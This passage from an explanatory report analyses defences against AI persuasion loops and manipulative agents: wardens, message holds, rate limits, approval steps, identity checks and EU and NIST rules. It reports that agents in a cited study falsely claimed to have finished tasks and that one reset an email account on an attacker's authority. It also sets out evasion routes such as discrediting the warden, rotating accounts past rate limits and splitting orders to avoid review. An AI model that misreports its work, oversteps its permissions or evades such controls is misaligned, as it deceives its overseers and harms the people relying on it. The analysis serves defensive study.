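| Whom to hire | 19 points | It often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

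The drop in the hiring task was not statistically significant. Across all four tasks, honest advisers succeeded 8.6 points less often when a warden was present. Some of that drop is harmless, since a person who shares one file instead of a folder loses very little.

Giving the persuader a person's personality scores made no significant difference. The estimates ranged from 19 points worse in the hiring task to 20 points better in the board pitch, so the study was probably too small to settle the question.

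### When is a warden worth having?

Half of the conversations in the trial were manipulative, which is far more than most people or agents face. If manipulation is rare, a warden mostly interferes with honest advice. Let π be the share of conversations that are manipulative, *L* the loss when manipulation succeeds, and *c* the loss when honest advice fails. With the trial's figures, a warden does more good than harm when

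$$\pi > \frac{8.6\,c}{8.6\,c + 35.0\,L}$$

If the two losses are equal, about 20% of conversations have to be manipulative for the warden to be worth using. If the loss from a successful manipulation is ten times the other loss, 2.4% is enough. A warden therefore makes more sense for high-stakes tasks, such as granting file access or signing contracts, than for low-stakes ones, such as choosing lunch.

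Wardens were less precise when models played the targets. Wachowiak and colleagues ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, including one in which a sales representative tries to sell a charity a subscription it doesn't need. For the main comparison, they used the strongest model in each of seven families as the persuader and the weakest as the target. The warden cut the persuader's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also lowered honest agents' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. If stopping an honest agent from succeeding is as harmful as letting a manipulative one succeed, these figures imply that the warden would do more good than harm only if more than about 40% of conversations were manipulative.

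A warden can work even if it is less capable than the persuader. A warden no more capable than the target cut the persuader's success rate to 13.5%, and one as capable as the persuader cut it to 10.8%. This helps a company that wants to protect its agents cheaply, or to run the warden on its own machines so that no outside firm reads the conversations.

Two simpler versions also worked to some extent. Telling the target to watch for pressure and ask for evidence worked fairly well, though not as well as several of the wardens. The researchers also tried a warden that could only announce a risk, without explaining it. The persuader's success rate was 23 points higher than with full explanations, so the explanation seems to matter, not just the warning. The researchers haven't repeated this comparison with people.

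Model targets followed the warden's advice against a persuader much more closely than human targets did. This helps when the warden is right, but it also gives great influence to whoever controls the warden. An attacker who could replace the warden or feed it false information might not need to persuade the target.

### Would a warden survive a persuader that adapts?

The trial didn't test a warden against a persuader that learns from its failures. The persuader's instructions didn't mention a warden, and nobody trained it against one. The 35-point drop therefore measures protection only against a persuader that hasn't started to adapt.

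A persuasion loop could adapt without seeing the warden's private notes, just by keeping the messages that still worked. The warden was weakest in the hiring task, where the decision depended on comparing two candidates, so a trained persuader could learn to present its case as a balanced list of pros and cons. It might also learn to discredit the warden in advance, for example by telling the target that security tools always object to good offers.

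Researchers could test whether a warden's protection lasts by training one copy of a persuader against targets that have a warden and another against targets that don't. If the first copy does much better than the second against new targets with wardens, the protection is temporary. Researchers could then retrain the warden too. Nobody seems to have run that kind of two-sided contest with open persuasion.

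Schroeder and colleagues propose a similar protection for social media, an "AI shield" that would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them or move them down the feed. It could score posts on the user's device to protect privacy. But if users also shared their reports to create an early warning, a swarm could report its opponents and vouch for its own posts.

They are warier of defensive agents that answer propaganda with clearly labelled messages, and would allow them only under independent oversight and after investigators had verified a propaganda campaign. A government could use such agents against its critics, and a flood of replies could drown out the people the agents were meant to protect. The agents would also start at a disadvantage, because they couldn't impersonate people or lie.

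### What would a delay do?

A delay reduces how often a persuader can learn from its results. Suppose a persuader needs three minutes to send a message, read the reply and write an improved version. It can make 480 successive revisions a day. If the platform holds every message for 57 minutes before delivering it, each cycle takes an hour and the persuader can make only 24. In general, with a cycle of *c* minutes and a hold of *h* minutes, the number of successive revisions per day is

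$$n = \frac{1440}{c + h}$$

The operator could respond by opening 20 accounts and testing 20 versions at once. This brings the number of trials back to 480 a day, but there are still only 24 rounds, because the operator can't use results that arrive at one o'clock to improve a version sent at noon.

The benefit of the extra accounts depends on how the persuader improves. In a simple model, each new version changes the persuader's score by a random amount from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The persuader keeps the best new version if it scores higher than the current one. The average gain per round is then 0.40 with one attempt and 1.87 with 20.

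| Set-up | Rounds per day | Versions per round | Total gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold, one account | 480 | 1 | 191 |
| 57-minute hold, one account | 24 | 1 | 10 |
| 57-minute hold, 20 accounts | 24 | 20 | 45 |

With 20 accounts, the persuader recovers about a quarter of its original speed. Real improvements would shrink as the messages got better. Real replies are also noisy, so extra accounts would help more than they do in the model, because the operator could send the same version to many targets and average the results.

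A rate limit is easier to get around than a hold. Suppose the platform delivers messages at once but allows each account only 24 a day. The operator could let 20 accounts take turns, each using what the previous one had just learned. The persuader would be back to 480 successive revisions a day. To prevent this, the platform would have to limit each operator rather than each account, which requires knowing who the operator is.

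Holds also slow down honest agents, though. A ten-message negotiation that used to take half an hour would take ten hours. A platform could reduce the delays by holding only messages to strangers, or only those that propose a large transaction. But a persuader could then build a relationship with harmless messages before making its pitch.

The bigger weakness of a hold is that a persuader can practise elsewhere. It could run thousands of rounds overnight against copies of open models, then send its finished pitch through the slow channel once. The hold limits only what the persuader learns from its real targets. That limit would still matter if skills learned on practice targets carry over poorly to real ones, which is likely for at least some tactics that work on models but not on people.

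Some agents already have a built-in delay. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had 30-minute timers. If they had replied to other agents only when those timers activated them, each could have completed at most 48 rounds a day.

### Limits on how far and how long agents talk

A cap can stop a message from spreading even if it doesn't slow anyone's learning. In Microsoft's test, usage limits stopped the relay message, although they weren't meant to prevent manipulation.

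A cap on how many others each agent can forward a message to would act earlier. If each persuaded agent contacts ten others and wins over 15% of them, it persuades an average of 1.5 agents, and the position keeps spreading. With a cap of six, the average falls to 0.9 and the spread eventually dies out, although the total persuaded would still be about ten times the number the persuader won over directly. A cap of three would lower the average to 0.45 and the total to less than twice the number won over directly.

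Limiting the number of turns in a conversation is less promising. The weakest models in the belief tests mostly gave way after the first message, so a limit of five turns would hardly have helped them. It would help more with targets that take longer to persuade, but it would also cut off honest explanations.

Agents need a rule for when to stop. Shapira and colleagues told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering emails it had already answered. They first asked it to keep track of its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. Without such a rule, two agents could keep a conversation going even with no persuader involved.

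### Who approves the costly steps?

If a person must approve every message, the campaign slows to human speed and loses most of the benefit of automation. Companies are more likely to require approval only for costly or irreversible steps, such as signing a contract or deleting files. The loop can then still run at full speed and the persuader can still learn, but a manipulated agent can do less damage before somebody notices.

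If a manager must approve any order above $500, a sales agent could learn to avoid review by proposing several orders of $499. A limit on an agent's total daily spending would prevent this.

Approval also works only if the right person gives it. When Shapira and colleagues' agent reset its email to protect a secret, it first asked for permission twice. Both times it asked the researcher who wanted the email gone, not the account's owner, which let the attacker authorise the attack.

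The person also needs accurate information. Several agents in that study reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A manager who approves an order based on the purchasing agent's summary may be reading the seller's claims, repeated by an agent that now accepts them. Showing the manager the original offer and an independent price would be safer, but few managers would read both for hundreds of orders a day. If they approve everything without looking, the step delays orders and adds little protection.

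### Hiding the results from the persuader

A loop can't improve without feedback on which messages worked. A social media platform could delay public counts of likes and shares by an hour, or publish only rounded figures. In the formula for successive revisions, delaying the counts has the same effect as holding the messages, because the persuader has to wait for its results either way. But it would be much less of a burden, because people could still talk to each other at normal speed.

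The platform can't hide all feedback, since replies stay visible and a persuader that reads them doesn't need engagement figures. Advertisers and ordinary users also rely on these figures, and researchers need them to find campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to give independent researchers more data, under privacy protections, so a platform would have to separate what it publishes from what it shares with researchers.

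When one agent tries to persuade another, the target controls much of the feedback the persuader gets. A purchasing agent could decline an offer without explaining why, so a sales agent would learn less from each refusal. Honest sellers would also learn less, including about what the buyer needs. But a seller can still learn from whether it made a sale.

The developer could also keep the target model's answer probabilities private. This wouldn't have stopped Liu and colleagues' persuader, which trained on an open model and then worked on commercial ones.

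Open models are a problem for every measure that depends on the persuader's owner. Wei and colleagues reduced misconduct by penalising it in training, but an operator who wants a manipulative persuader won't add the penalty. Operators can also turn off an open model's safeguards, as those behind the 2026 campaigns usually did. The developer can't withdraw the model or monitor how they use it. Measures that protect the target or slow the channel don't depend on the persuader's owner.

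### Should agents have to prove who they are?

Verified identity would make several other limits harder to evade. If every agent had to prove who owned it, a platform could apply a single limit to an operator with 20 accounts. Verification would also have let a target in Microsoft's test see that all three false auditors had the same owner.

Verifying an agent's identity doesn't show whether the agent is honest. A supplier's agent with valid credentials can still lie to a buyer about having another interested customer. But verification does give the buyer somebody to hold responsible afterwards.

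Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of origin one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive. They want governments to encourage passkeys, cryptographic proofs of identity and reputations that carry over between platforms. They acknowledge that millions of people online have no official identification, that biometric checks create privacy risks and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. They also note that a real-name rule could expose dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely.

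One suggested compromise is to let people post anonymously after a verification step. A trusted service could confirm that one real person stands behind an account without telling the platform who it is. Regular checks would make it harder to use stolen accounts, and a small subscription fee would discourage large networks. At $1 a month, a network of 1,000 accounts would cost its operator $12,000 a year, which might deter a scammer but is a small sum for a government.

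Rules designed for people don't fit agents well. One person usually needs only a few accounts, but a company may have good reasons to run thousands of agents. A limit per owner that is high enough for large honest businesses would also allow enough agents for a persuasion loop. Getting credentials also takes time and money, which is a greater burden for a small supplier than for a large one.

### Taking away the payment

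Some operators manipulate for money, so platforms can discourage them by making manipulation unprofitable. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms stop paying for content that malicious swarms spread, and discount fake engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue. They also want platforms to publish independently audited figures for bot traffic.

Platforms have a reason to resist controls on fake accounts, because these accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose pressuring platforms, for example by removing those that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. They warn that a government could use such powers selectively against platforms it dislikes. Politicians may also be reluctant to restrict tools that help their own campaigns.

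These policies depend on knowing which engagement is fake. If a platform cut payments based on flags like those in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's test, some honest publishers would lose income for covering the same stories as their neighbours. An appeal process would help, and Schroeder and colleagues want companies to notify flagged accounts promptly.

Ending payments would most affect scams and companies that sell followers. It would do little against a state, which pays for influence without expecting a profit, or a firm whose client pays it directly.

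In markets between agents, sellers gain from persuasion by making sales. A contract could let the buyer cancel any order that depended on a false claim, so the seller would not profit from a lie the buyer discovered. But the buyer would have to commit to checking a fixed share of claims, as in the game of lying and checking.

### A shared record of incidents

Schroeder and colleagues also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would collect evidence of AI influence campaigns in a common format. Platforms would supply narrowly defined data, with protections for users' privacy, and vetted researchers could analyse it in a secure setting. Journalists and whistleblowers would add evidence that the platforms didn't have. An impartial body would investigate serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports.

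National regulators could use the observatory's reports as evidence for fines or sanctions, which the observatory wouldn't impose itself. These penalties would take months to change incentives, while a loop can revise its messages in minutes. The observatory might help sooner by connecting evidence that no single platform holds, since a swarm can use several platforms at once.

A monitor would probably see little of what happens between companies' agents. Both sides of a negotiation may regard their logs as trade secrets, so they would need a reason to share them, such as a contract that requires both to keep logs in case of a dispute.

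### What does EU law cover when the target is an agent?

The law covers very little persuasion between AI agents unless a person is also involved. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Article 50 requires AI systems to disclose that they are AI.

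The EU AI Act's existing bans and its disclosure duties both now apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It left the existing bans in place, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, and the disclosure duties began to apply on 2 August.

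The ban on manipulation concerns harm to people's decisions. If a sales agent deceives a purchasing agent, the ban probably doesn't apply to the deception itself. A regulator could argue that it applies if the purchasing agent passes the false claim to a manager, who then makes a harmful decision. That argument would be harder to make if no person decided anything, even though the purchasing agent's company would lose just as much money. An ordinary bad deal also might not count as significant harm.

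The text of the EU AI Act doesn't directly address how to slow or stop a persuasion loop. As Conventus Law points out, it doesn't use the word "agent", and the European Commission considered adding rules about agents through the Omnibus but decided against it.

The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, dated 20 July, exclude background exchanges between AI systems, including agents, whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. Two agents negotiating with nobody reading their messages would therefore not have to make any disclosure to each other. Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, with a similar exception for content that only machines process.

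The duties apply again when an agent might be dealing with a person. An agent that negotiates or signs contracts with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't tell in advance whether its agent will meet people should design it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. In a market with both human and AI buyers, a sales agent would probably have to identify itself to almost everyone.

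The guidelines also require an agent to identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as authorisation, including when it has relied on the output of another AI. This could be the most useful rule for the retailer in the overnight market. The manager who approves the orders in the morning should learn that the purchasing agent relied on another AI's claims, though not necessarily which of those claims were false.

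### Does the law reward human review?

Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health, must label it as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says this duty doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text (a spell-check doesn't count) and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

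A campaign that posts political text automatically therefore has to label it, which gives campaigns a reason to keep people in the cycle. A slower operation that pays knowledgeable people to review each text can still publish AI-written persuasion without a label, provided that somebody takes responsibility for it.

A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Its duties apply to open-source systems too, but not to a developer that releases only a model rather than a complete AI system. They can also apply to operators outside the EU who intend their output for people there. But an influence operation that hides its identity is unlikely to label its posts, and national authorities would have to find it before they could fine it.

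### Rules and standards for agent identity

In the EU, the closest thing to a binding rule on agent identity is the duty to tell people whom an agent is acting for. The Commission doesn't prescribe a technical method, but it suggests the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store electronic proof of who an agent is and what its owner has authorised it to do. This proof could also be useful between two agents, but the duty doesn't require them to exchange it.

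In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* to support industry-led technical standards and open protocols that let agents work together securely. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST took comments on this draft until 2 April. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo's (2026) announcement of his 10 November talk on the next steps.
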